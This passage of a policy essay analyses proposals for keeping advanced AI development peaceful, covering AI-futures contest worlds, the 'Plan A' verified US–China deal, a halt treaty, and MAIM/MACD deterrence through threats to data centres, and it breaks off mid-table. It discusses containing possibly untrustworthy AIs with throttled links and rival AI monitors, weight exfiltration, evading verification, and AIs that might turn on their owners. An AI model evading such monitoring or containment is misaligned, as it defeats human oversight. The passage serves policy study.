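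Yass thinks the plan would still work, because the inspection only has to catch some dangerous systems some of the time, and a single clear confession might be enough to stop the race. That is a fair reason to act on an inspection that finds danger, but it gives no reason to trust one that finds none. A company whose model passed would still have an official-looking reason to release it. Yass's own entry at first accidentally implied that passing showed an AI to be safe, and he had to correct it.

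### Near-wars and monitoring

In *Timeline to 2045* (2022), David Wood imagines human conflicts that serve as warnings. Iran and Israel fight a cyberwar in 2024, the fall of Russia's president causes turmoil in many countries in 2026, North and South Korea exchange a few missiles in 2027, and a cyber battle breaks out over Taiwan in 2028. A new generation of leaders decides "never again" and agrees to let independent, specialised AIs monitor all work on potential weapons of mass destruction. The public distrusts the surveillance at first, but cryptographic methods persuade people that nobody can misuse it.

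Wood names three conditions for voluntary cooperation. Leaders must understand how a disaster could happen, as they did after scientists publicised the danger of nuclear winter in the early 1980s. They must also believe that the restrictions will not block useful products, and be confident that everyone else faces the same limits. Countries that still refuse face economic sanctions from a club of democracies, which in his scenario grows out of the G7 in 2023 and has 90 members by 2034. The G7 made no such change in 2023.

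He models the monitoring on existing agreements about chemical and biological weapons. The comparison fits chemical weapons better, because an international body conducts inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, although states have discussed one for decades.

A larger problem is that the crises have to be frightening enough to change policy but still stop short of a major war. If each of the four had a 10% chance of growing into one, the world would have only about a 66% chance of getting through them all. Wagner relies on the same kind of luck in 2038. Near misses can help by prompting governments to change policy, but a government cannot sensibly plan to have them.

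### AIs that merge

Wood separately addresses who controls advanced AI. From the late 2020s, developers program every advanced AI to use only the resources that people have explicitly given it, which stops stronger AIs from taking over weaker ones. As the AIs begin to provide services to one another, the boundaries between them blur, and by the 2040s nobody can usefully distinguish "the Alphabet AGI" from "the Tencent AGI".

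The leading American and Chinese AI systems become dependent on each other gradually and without a treaty, but this would be harder than it sounds. Both governments would have to watch it happen and choose not to intervene. Either could stop the process by keeping its military and intelligence systems separate, and would have more reason to do so as those systems became more useful. Every developer would also have to install the rule about resources, including those who expected to gain by breaking it.

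Even a complete merger would not necessarily bring peace. In Wood's world, local political leaders still use the shared AGI for different purposes. Two hostile governments could use the same system to plan against each other, unless it refused to help.

### A central AI that outgrows countries

The team from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) imagined one AI system for the whole world. In its scenario, a supercomputer beneath Marie Byrd Land, a part of Antarctica that no country claims, runs Core Central, which directs a network of largely independent continental and regional "Cores". Most people deal only with "Avatars", friendlier AIs that work as teachers, doctors and diplomats.

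Countries come under the system without anyone conquering them. John Burden, a team member, told the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast that trading blocs in Europe, Africa and South America first grow into closer political unions. Governments then adopt the AI because it helps them govern. Since it advises many countries at once, it looks for decisions that are fair to all of them. Cooperation increases as a result, almost by accident. Countries that stayed out see the benefits and join. When the timeline ends, the countries are about to vote on merging into a single state.

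The team preferred one AGI to several because two powerful systems with slightly different values might fight, even if both were benevolent. But Burden acknowledged that a world organised around one system could become totalitarian. The story's safeguards are a large increase in funding for AI alignment from the late 2020s and a new United Nations agency whose human and Avatar staff check that Core Central considers many cultures' values. The agency is a weak check on the Cores, however, because an AI system founded it and some of its inspectors are AIs that receive instructions from the Cores.

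Letting countries join one at a time is attractive because nobody has to negotiate a world government from scratch. It works best for small countries, which gain a voice they did not have. Burden expects historically powerful nations to lose their relative position and dictators to lose their power. The countries with the most to lose are therefore the ones that could fight a great-power war, and the system can't secure peace until they join. He also says that Core Central nudges societies towards unity through decisions that may be unpopular at first, which might well lead the Chinese or US government to refuse to join.

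"Digital Nations", by Conrad Whitaker, Tracey Kamande and Dexter Findley, also moves away from today's states by imagining that countries become virtual. The three were living in Kenya when they wrote it (Future of Life Institute, 2023). The institute's podcast on the entry raises the idea of people bringing up AGIs as fellow citizens. A country that depended less on territory would offer an invader less to take, but its servers would still have to be somewhere, and a rival could attack them.

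### Weapons that disarm, and an AGI in quarantine

The HARMONIC AGI Team answered the question about war with a "Jedi Force Framework". In the 2030s, a decentralised group of anonymous engineers builds technology that can disable weapons. As it improves, war stops being a useful way to settle disputes. But the technology would itself be a powerful weapon, because a state that got hold of it first could threaten its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The plan would work only if the engineers stayed neutral and the major powers left them alone.

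In the same team's other, more modest proposal, leaders consult AI tools that compare their positions with past events and estimate how a conflict would turn out. This could help when two governments each expect to win. Both would have to trust the tool, and it would need accurate information about their forces, which they normally try to hide.

"Hall of Mirrors" avoids a race to AGI without relying on an agreement between governments. Only DeepMind has an AGI, named Siren, and keeps it under such strict quarantine that it screens and monitors even the people who hear Siren's music. Nobody else is seriously trying to build one. High computing costs and political disputes have slowed progress, and less general AI is already so good that most people cannot tell it from AGI. In reality, several American companies are now competing to build AGI.

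Vassar thought his own world was unlikely. He told the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop even as fast as it does in his story while people handle it carefully enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. He thought humanity would probably survive because he expected AGI to arrive more slowly than in the story. He also describes the story's world as very unstable and says it will eventually need a more permanent solution than the quarantine. If he is right about the odds, the contest's combination of AGI by 2040 and a happy 2045 is far-fetched.

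### How the six worlds compare

The makers of six of these worlds explain both what keeps the peace and who has the most advanced AI.

| World | What makes governments cooperate or hold back | Most advanced AI by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| World 88 (Wagner) | A false invasion alarm, after years of reform | One international programme |
| To Light (Yass) | An AI's prediction of human extinction | One international programme |
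| Wood's world | A series of near-wars | Separate AIs that have merged |
| Core Central (Cambridge team) | The practical benefits of joining | One worldwide system |
| HARMONIC AGI | Technology that disables weapons, and simulations of conflict | One system, begun by an American company |
| Hall of Mirrors (Vassar, Franklin and Hidysmith) | Little interest in building AGI | One quarantined system |

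Three of the six worlds depend on a scare. Six worlds cannot show how common any pattern is among all 144 entries, particularly as four of the six won prizes. But they come from very different writers, and all six still end with a single AGI or a single programme in charge of the most advanced AI. The rules required a balance between three powers, yet none of these teams described rivals that each kept their own AGI for years and stayed at peace. Wood comes closest, but his AIs have merged by the 2040s. Perhaps the teams thought several rival AGIs were too dangerous for a hopeful story. The entries offer little guidance for a world in which the United States and China both have AGI and neither will give it up.

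### Hard choices and lucky facts

One commenter on the Future of Life Institute's launch post worried that entrants would reach their good endings by setting important variables to "easy mode". The commenter argued that people asked in January 2020 for hopeful stories about Covid would have made the virus less deadly, the masks more effective and the public more obedient. A government that planned from such stories might have ordered lockdowns strict enough to do serious damage but too mild to control the disease. The commenter advised the organisers to have entrants start from realistic conditions and reach good endings through what people do, even if that required very hard reforms, since people can at least attempt those.

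By that standard, Wagner's new institutions and the Cambridge team's increase in safety funding are legitimate parts of a hopeful story. Yass's inspection is a mixed case, because researchers can work on the tools, but political will cannot make an AI store its knowledge in a form that people can read. Vassar's slow progress depends partly on funding and partly on how hard AGI is to build.

Wagner says that good government begins more or less by accident in the world he imagined. He doesn't expect that to happen in reality, and he has told readers not to treat his story or any other entry as a sign that AI alignment will work itself out. He thinks ideas such as futarchy need people who will persuade organisations to try them and find out where they work.

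## A verified agreement between the United States and China

None of the six contest worlds compared above left the United States and China at peace while each kept its own AGI. The AI Futures Project tried to describe such a world in "AI 2040: Plan A", which it released in July 2026. In the scenario, American and Chinese companies go on building better AI for about a decade, while their governments limit the pace and inspect each other's data centres. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a commentary on the plan, describes it as basically an arms control deal and calls the idea old and simple. The plan adds new detail on how two governments that expect each other to cheat could keep such a deal.

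### Terms and timetable

In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in about 2030 without a deal. By the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI releases has convinced the American president that the government has lost control of events. Slowing down alone would let China take the lead, so in 2029 the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. According to Astral Codex Ten, they take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing chips, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can visit.

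Each government still regulates its own companies, and the plan has no global regulator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling AI, but they must use monitored data centres and publish their research. From the early 2030s, both countries apply the same limit on how capable a new system may be, and they raise it at the same time and by the same amount. Other countries join later, mostly as observers, and follow the rules in return for access to AI, data centres on their own territory and a share of the wealth.

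In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling, because the best systems are now about as good as top human experts. These systems may not be trustworthy, so the data centres' outside connections are kept so slow that copying a system's weights over the network would take decades. Guards search people who enter or leave, and AIs from rival companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. The pause comes before superintelligence because these precautions would not contain one. During the pause, researchers use the expert-level systems to work out how to make more capable ones safe. In the scenario, they succeed by about 2040, when governments hand some final powers to AI systems and the move to superintelligence begins.

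The date is a guess, not a term of the deal. Rodriguez and Cox, who published an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, note that the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment by then.

### Finding and watching the chips

Joint control of new chips is plausible because so few companies make them. A United Nations brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), reports that TSMC manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. The two governments would tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, then send inspectors to check that they did. Astral Codex Ten calls this part easy, since all the important companies are in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of them. Taiwan makes it harder, because Beijing claims the island and putting Chinese inspectors in TSMC's factories would be politically explosive in Taipei.

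Most existing chips sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so governments can find them. Governments can trace many of the others through manufacturers' sales records. By one estimate, the search would trace 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo similarly estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other.

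A third estimate concerns deliberate cheating. It comes from a supplement quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open problems from the same project. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could end up with between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. That range is an 80% confidence interval, and the 98.5% figure is close to its pessimistic end. The range also assumes that the United States carries out the policy competently, though nobody has ever attempted such a count.

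Inspectors would then need equipment that shows what the chips are doing, which would take an estimated one to two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, with perhaps 0.1–1% added to the cost of each new data centre. For a $10 billion data centre, that would be $10–100 million, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Time is a bigger problem. If work began only when the two presidents shook hands in 2029, the equipment might not be ready until 2031, after the race would have ended. The scenario therefore includes an earlier crash programme on verification to avoid that delay.

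Outside research gives the idea moderate support. Researchers writing for RAND concluded in 2025 that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips, and they identified six largely independent ways of doing it. If the methods were fully independent and each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only about 1.6% of the time. But a government could weaken several methods at once by obstructing inspectors. The conclusion that states could "eventually" verify compliance also leaves open whether the technology would be ready by 2030.

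Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, had reached a similar conclusion from the history of nuclear treaties. He found that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI agreement would shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. The two conclusions are not independent, because Baker later co-wrote the RAND report. Unlike a warhead, which is dangerous wherever it is, the same AI chip can serve customers or train a forbidden system. Inspectors therefore need to count the chips and then learn something about what they are being used for.

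### What a covert project could achieve

Either government might use the untraced chips for a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the others. In the scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project, China has computing power equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The world had the equivalent of 200 million at the start of 2029, and developers used roughly half of that for AI research. The covert project therefore has about one two-hundredth of the computing power used for AI research before the deal.

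A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worked out that this project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why it should need more than ten years when the leading developers had been only about a year away. One of the authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project would have very little of it.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. If the speed of research rose with the square root of compute, a project with one two-hundredth of the compute would be about 14 times slower and would need 14 years for one year's work, which matches the scenario. If speed rose only with the cube root, it would need about six years. A larger project would also be faster. With 1.4% of the world's compute, the top of the authors' range, it would need about six years under the square-root rule. The authors' own model is more reassuring.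 According to Astral Codex Ten, it gives more than a decade even for a project that uses the entire untraced 1.5%. The authors admit to substantial uncertainty, and members of the team had different intuitions about it during the writing.

Published research would help a covert project, since its staff could read everything the legal projects discovered. The plan therefore tries to get most of its progress from additional chips, which the covert project can't share, and relatively little from better algorithms. The legal projects should also stay ahead while the ceiling is rising, but once they pause in the mid-2030s, a covert project could keep going and start to catch up. According to the plan, other governments would very likely have detected it by then, and verification technology should be much better by 2040.

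### Why the authors want to finish by about 2040

A longer pause would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but arms agreements tend not to last. The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010 to limit their long-range nuclear forces, and it took effect in 2011 (Belfer Center, *Post New START*, 2026). Russia suspended it in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no legally binding limits on their nuclear forces (Woolf, *Four options for arms control after New START*, 2026). Still, New START and the earlier START treaty together gave a few decades of arms control. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left in 2018.

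Neither agreement ended because inspectors had found a secret arsenal. International inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments when the United States left. In *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, Weaver (2025) argued against accepting a Russian offer to keep the limits for another year. He pointed out that Washington could no longer check Russian compliance, that Russia had violated at least nine arms control agreements under Putin, and that the United States now had to consider China's nuclear forces as well as Russia's. The last of these reasons had little to do with Russian conduct. A verified AI agreement could likewise fail because a new president disliked it or a war elsewhere damaged relations.

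If the deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57% chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040 and an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. At 10% a year, its chance of reaching 2040 would be 31%. Two treaties are too few to establish the right rate, and the risk would vary from year to year, but they still make it hard to defend a plan that needs 50 years of uninterrupted cooperation.

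A collapse could also leave the world worse off than if nobody had signed. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that compute would keep growing during the deal, so a renewed race might begin with ten or a hundred times as much and go correspondingly faster. The AI researcher Tom Davidson calls this accumulated compute "dry tinder". His criticism has led the project to consider a version that limits chips more and algorithms less. Under the existing plan, the parties would disable the new data centres if the deal failed.

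A long delay also becomes harder to verify as chips and algorithms improve. If a university's hardware could one day train a dangerous AI, no inspection system could keep track of every possible site. Astral Codex Ten adds that the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might reduce accumulates during a delay. These pressures all favour finishing within a decade or two.

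Kokotajlo isn't sure that ten years would be enough to solve alignment, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if people had to do the work without expert-level AI. Letting governments extend the pause is sensible, but they would be extending an old treaty just as a covert project caught up.

### A halt instead of a controlled climb

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, propose halting dangerous AI advances until development can proceed safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted the agreement for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Like Plan A, it calls for a coalition led by the United States and China, and relies on verification because the parties don't trust each other. But it would restrict both the scale of AI training and some kinds of research, whereas Plan A opens research to everyone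 and has a rising ceiling. People could keep using current AI that was safe.

Under Article VII of a related draft treaty, an international agency would continuously monitor declared groups of chips, using inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of electricity, heat and network traffic. Operators would also declare which jobs their chips had run, and the agency could rerun some of those jobs at its own facility to check the declarations.

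A halt is easier to define than a moving ceiling because the parties would not have to agree every year on how much more dangerous the next systems could be. But they would have to do without the expert-level AIs that Plan A relies on for safety research, so they might need the agreement to last much longer.

The AI Futures Project includes a shutdown, called Plan S, among four alternatives to Plan A. One of the authors told a commenter on the project's announcement that Plan S was a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Their main worry is that the shutdown would eventually break down and the race would resume. Another commenter suggested destroying much of the chip stock, as well as the factories and specialised machines that make chips. Rebuilding might take 10–20 years, long enough for governments to negotiate again.

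That would answer much of the objection about treaty collapse. The author who replied thought this version might be as good as Plan A, but saw a problem with covert projects. A hidden group of 100,000 chips might give a country a large advantage if the world had given up advanced AI, though it would give little in a world full of powerful legal AI. The commenter replied that governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip factories would probably be too frightened to cheat, and put the chance that spies would find a covert project above 70%.

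The details of a shutdown could easily make it counterproductive. One reader noted that Plan S appears to let chip research and factory construction continue. If they did, decades of improvement would make the eventual race much faster. Another participant preferred an intermediate option in which governments let algorithms improve but severely restrict the supply of compute, and guessed that this could gain 15–30 years. The choice depends partly on whether one expects relations between the great powers to improve during the wait. The commenter who wanted to destroy the factories hoped that America and China might one day be as friendly as France and Germany are now. Somebody who expects relations to get worse has more reason to act while they are still good.

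### Settling disputes

Plan A covers how to detect violations in much more detail than what the parties may do when they disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, cites an example from the scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results with a method that would let AI keep learning on the job. The method could be extremely valuable, but assessors test an AI before its release, so their tests would not cover what it learned afterwards. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

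According to the critique, treaties are supposed to reduce how many questions raw power decides. A government that has let its economy depend on a rival's restraint will want to know what steps come between a complaint and the destruction of its data centres. It is also hard to imagine a procedure that both sides would accept, because a vote between two parties can end in a tie and neither would want a third country to break it.

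Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and was willing to adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. He thinks muddling through is still better than the present race if everyone can see what everyone else is doing. New START gives this view some support, since its commission let the United States and Russia raise complaints but could not impose a ruling on either. Woolf considers the confidence and personal connections that come from regular talks critical to reducing nuclear dangers. Kokotajlo expects something similar on a larger scale under Plan A, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact even though each side still spies on the other. He compares this to the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union.

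Plan A would be harder to maintain than the comparison with New START suggests, though. New START set numerical limits that the parties did not have to renegotiate whenever the technology advanced, while Plan A requires a new decision each time the ceiling rises or a new technique appears. Keeping the ceiling in place by default until both governments agreed to raise it would prevent the most reckless decisions, but it would also give each side a veto that it could use to extract concessions on Taiwan or tariffs.

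Most disputes would also be less clear than the one in the scenario. A commenter on the announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that makes its AI subtly better. In this example, the American regulator's 200 staff are also handling complaints about biased AI and an offshore data centre that harms fish. By the time American and Chinese officials have discussed the paper, European and American companies have copied the method. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and would rather have governments control chips and factories because they can see them. This is one of the better arguments for limiting compute more tightly.

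### Officials who explain the evidence away

If inspectors report that a data centre used more electricity than its declared work required, somebody still has to decide whether this was an accounting error or the first sign of a covert project. The plan's appendix on how the deal could fail describes several cases in which the monitoring works but people do not act on the findings. In these cases, regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials approve a weak safety argument because they want the project to succeed, or a leader pushes ahead and dares the others to stop him.

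Officials might also have sound reasons to dismiss a real warning. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a serious violation in a given year, and monitors raise an alarm in 90% of years with a violation and 10% of years without one. An alarm then has only a 32% chance of being real. An official who assumed it was false would usually be right, and would be under pressure to call it false because a public accusation might end the treaty. But treating every alarm as proof of a violation would end the treaty even sooner.

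Better equipment would reduce false alarms, and a second independent check would make a correct alarm harder to dismiss. If the second method were as accurate as the first and their errors were unrelated, there would be about an 81% chance of a real violation when both raised an alarm. The parties could also agree in advance that a certain type of alarm automatically allows an inspection without implying guilt. These measures would not stop a leader who had already decided to ignore the result.

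### Surveillance of AI use

To check what chips are doing, inspectors need access to information passing through data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the same access would let governments read almost anything people did with AI. This would be far more intrusive than it sounds today, because the paper predicts that most of the economy will run on AI. People might use it to write a business plan, design a product or plan an election campaign.

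The plan includes some privacy protection through zero data retention, under which a provider doesn't keep users' requests. According to the critique, full protection would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power worldwide, and a weaker, probabilistic form would cover another 100 million. Up to 100 billion could run without either. At those limits, about 99.9% of the computing power would have no such protection. Another objection in the critique is that the plan has elaborate penalties for leaving the agreement but nothing comparable to make governments respect privacy. One commenter asked why China would agree to this version when it could ask for the same deal without the privacy rules.

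Kokotajlo replied that Plan A would still work if much more computing power had full protection and if the plan dropped its ban on open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. He also argued that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI and the public would know less about it. In his view, only Plan S is plausibly less worrying in this respect. If his concession about data retention is correct, the low limits on private use are not technically necessary and could be changed.

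*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by the writer of the Astral Codex Ten blog, addresses the broader charge that tracking chips requires a "global panopticon". It recounts a Washington insider's complaint that technology people would insist that only a world dictatorship could enforce regulations he considered obvious. This is a fair reply about chip tracking, because a government can know which building contains a chip without knowing what users asked the AI running on it. Whether inspectors could read users' requests is a separate concern, which depends on how they verify the work done inside the building.

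### Whether China would sign

Plan A tries hard to make China's decision believable. It argues that Chinese leaders would share American worries about social disruption and loss of control. China would also be losing the race in 2029, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Salib's view that China will not accept permanent second place also makes the decision more plausible, because Plan A lets Chinese companies catch up.

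This argument works only if Chinese leaders believe they are losing something vital. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, while China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies. Chinese leaders might well think they can close the gap, or that eight months won't be decisive. Either way, they would have little reason to accept some of the most invasive inspections in history.

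Kokotajlo accepted that this would significantly undermine the argument. He added that the United States would then become more willing, because the country falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. But both countries have to be willing at the same time. If the American lead is large enough to frighten China, the United States may not want to give it up, and if the lead disappears, China may lose interest. A shared fear of losing control of AI would make agreement easier, since that fear would not depend on who was ahead.

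The interests of Chinese leaders may also differ from those of the country. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that Plan A distinguishes between the president, Congress and company executives in America but mostly treats China as one actor. A deal that made ordinary Chinese people much richer could still weaken Xi and the party elite. Another commenter replied that the alternative for these leaders was to lose the race, and perhaps their power or their lives. That gives them a strong reason to sign if they expect superintelligence soon, but hardly any if they see AI mainly as an important industry.

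Chinese officials' public statements don't settle whether China would agree to slow down. Semafor, citing CNBC, reported around the time of Plan A's release that China's top diplomat had said Beijing was "accelerating the establishment of a global AI cooperation organization". This shows an interest in international rules, or at least in leading the writing of them, but it isn't an offer to slow down or to admit American inspectors. The claim that China has already rejected a slowdown comes from Sacks, an American official who opposes one himself.

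### Whether the United States would sign

America would have to give up more, at least on paper, because it is ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in which a leading power also restrained itself to get a deal. He thinks Americans have better reasons for restraint this time. Superintelligence might turn on the country that has it, which nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do. It might also let a president become a dictator at home, which would be hard to do with nuclear weapons.

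Despite those reasons, an agreement would be politically difficult. Axios' *First look* (2026), reporting on the scenario's release, mentions a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and a Trump administration that had only recently taken up AI safety. Semafor's columnist thought the plan read a bit like a "fairy tale" in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Investors would resist as well. A commenter on the announcement expected the opening pause to cause a stock market crash 30–50% as large as the crash from a decision to destroy the whole chip supply chain.

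A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* asked how the American government was supposed to change so much. One author replied that the plan requires the government to abandon the status quo and so probably won't happen. A later attempt may have more support, because AI will have affected more people by then, but it would also be more dangerous, because a covert project that began well into an intelligence explosion would start with much better AI. The author therefore favours trying to persuade both the present administration and any that follow.

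Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should begin by regulating its own companies and then invite China to do the same. He expects the regulation to slow Chinese developers too, because they build heavily on American progress. An advantage of this approach is that it can start without a treaty. But it conflicts somewhat with the scenario's opening, in which the president seeks a joint agreement because analysts warn that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it.

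"We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," Kokotajlo told Axios, even if the audience probably won't listen. The authors give a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. These figures imply about a 4–17% chance that the world both adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

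## Deterrence through threats to data centres

Inspectors can report that a government has broken an AI agreement, but they cannot force it to comply. Plan A therefore adds the threat that each country could destroy most of the other's computing power. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would rely on a threat of sabotage without any agreement. Both ideas come from nuclear deterrence, though some parts of nuclear deterrence apply to AI much better than others.

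### The nuclear model

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), two nuclear powers don't attack each other because either could still destroy the other after being attacked. This requires survivable forces, meaning weapons that an enemy can't eliminate in a surprise attack. Missile submarines are the best example, since they are very hard to find at sea. If a surprise attack destroyed 95% of a country's 1,000 warheads, the remaining 50 could still wreck the attacker's largest cities, so the country doesn't need to fire first, or even quickly.

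MAD also works better when there is a clear sign of attack. Radar stations and satellites can detect a missile launch, and each government knows the other has them. By the time a government decides whether to retaliate, it may have little left to lose, so an attacker can hardly count on it to hold back.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argued that any state making an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The clearest trigger would be a project about to start an intelligence explosion, because the explosion could give one state a decisive strategic advantage. Ordinary AI products would not be a trigger.

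The responses form an escalation ladder. Rivals might begin by spying on the project, then covertly sabotage its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, with missile strikes as a last resort. Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, describes similar options in a 2026 report on what the United States should do if China is about to reach AGI first. The passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* present air strikes as the most dangerous option, although the headline makes the report sound like a call for them. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

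*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an analysis of MAIM, separates the prediction that states will sabotage each other's AI projects from the recommendation that governments encourage this and prepare to do it well. The argument for the recommendation is that a country that could not build superintelligence alone would have to proceed on terms its rivals at least tacitly accepted. Progress would then be slower, with more time for safety research, and no single country or company would dominate. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation, for instance because they expected the sabotage to lead to war.

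Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognised that the arrangement would take work to keep stable. They wanted governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and to put AI data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. Governments would also let rivals see some of what happened inside the data centres, which should make the rivals less likely to mistake a large commercial service for a bid for dominance.

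MAIM works only if data centres stay easy to damage, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive an attack. A state that buried its computers under a mountain could therefore escape the threat, and China's heavily protected site in "AI 2027" is a step in this direction. *To MAIM or Not to MAIM* calls MAIM unrealistic and proposes making systems harder to disable, much as companies already protect their networks. This is sensible for the owner of any one data centre, but if both countries did it, neither could stop the other's project.

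MAIM also requires a government to act before it suffers any harm. Carrying out the threat would be a preventive attack, with the dangers discussed earlier, and the target would almost certainly call it aggression.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

Under mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), countries would make this vulnerability part of a treaty. The AI Futures Project says that the countries in Plan A enter MACD intentionally. In that scenario, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its new ones in Canada, next to the United States.

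*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, explains the choice of countries. The United States could not defend a data centre in Mongolia against China, but its staff could destroy the equipment as they left, so that China could not use it. Chinese staff in Canada could do the same. If the data centres were much further from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, or one might seize and hold them. Both might also decide that destroying them was too much trouble. The author hopes that under the chosen arrangement each country would destroy its own equipment, so nobody would need to bomb it.

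Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes how each country could also control the other's chips. American chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and its essay is the most detailed criticism of MACD so far.

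A country that broke the agreement would lose nearly all the computing power it had built since signing. It would keep its chips in "cold storage", a smaller stock that each country would set aside at the start to preserve roughly the balance of power from before the deal. Total computing power grows about 10,000-fold in the scenario between 2030 and 2040, so if the cold-storage chips equalled the stock in 2030, they would amount to about 0.01% of the total by 2040.

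Destroying only the data centres would not be enough, because a country that kept its chip factories and robots could soon rebuild them. Plan A therefore also confines factories and robots to special economic zones that the rival can easily destroy. Forethought concludes that carrying out the threat would destroy the vast majority of the physical economy.

### Dry tinder

Plan A needs such an extreme threat because governments hold back AI software, partly so that covert projects have less to copy, while companies keep building data centres. The extra computing power also lets developers accept a "safety tax", using a safer but less efficient kind of AI and making up the difference with more chips.

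The drawback is that the hardware accumulates. Forethought compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds enormous structures out of dry tinder to study the fire. If the fire then gets loose, it will spread much faster.

The plan's own figures show how much faster. Computing power grows about fivefold each year from 2030 to the start of 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total. After one more year at that rate and six slower years, it has grown about another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, and a 10,000-fold increase is four, so:

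- in 2033, the explosion would be 5² = 25 times faster than in 2030;
- in 2040, it would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which Forethought rounds to 600.

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

These figures may be too dramatic. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some research takes time however many chips are available. An experiment might need to run for a week, for example. If such waiting made up 10% of the original year, the explosion would take at least 36 days, even in 2040. That would give a rival much longer to respond, though the explosion would still be ten times faster than in 2030.

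Computing power may also matter less than the AI Futures Project estimates. If the speed of research rose only with the square root of computing power, the explosion in 2040 would take just under four days, and with the cube root it would take about 17 days. That would be a reason to worry less about dry tinder but more about covert projects, because having few chips would slow them down less.

Software accumulates too, because companies keep publishing new algorithms, including some that the governments ban as too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could start using all the banned algorithms almost at once. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also acquire enough hardware for a very fast intelligence explosion, so there would be more potential defectors.

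A slowdown that collapsed could therefore be worse than no slowdown. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts this, and cites a co-author's estimate of about a 50% chance that the deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. Forethought points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could not be much worse. But if the risk without a deal were only 10%, perhaps because a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion, the extra hardware could raise that risk substantially.

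Suppose that the deal has a 50% chance of collapsing. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if it holds, 10% if nobody ever signs it, and 40% if it collapses and leaves all the hardware in place. The overall risk with the deal is then 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%, more than twice the risk without it. If MACD lowers the risk after a collapse to 10% whenever it works, it must work in at least 83% of collapses for the deal to be worth signing. If the risk is instead 80% without a deal and 95% after a collapse, with the other numbers unchanged, the deal lowers the overall risk to 50% even if MACD never works.

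### The three arrangements compared

| | MAD | MAIM | MACD |
|---|---|---|---|
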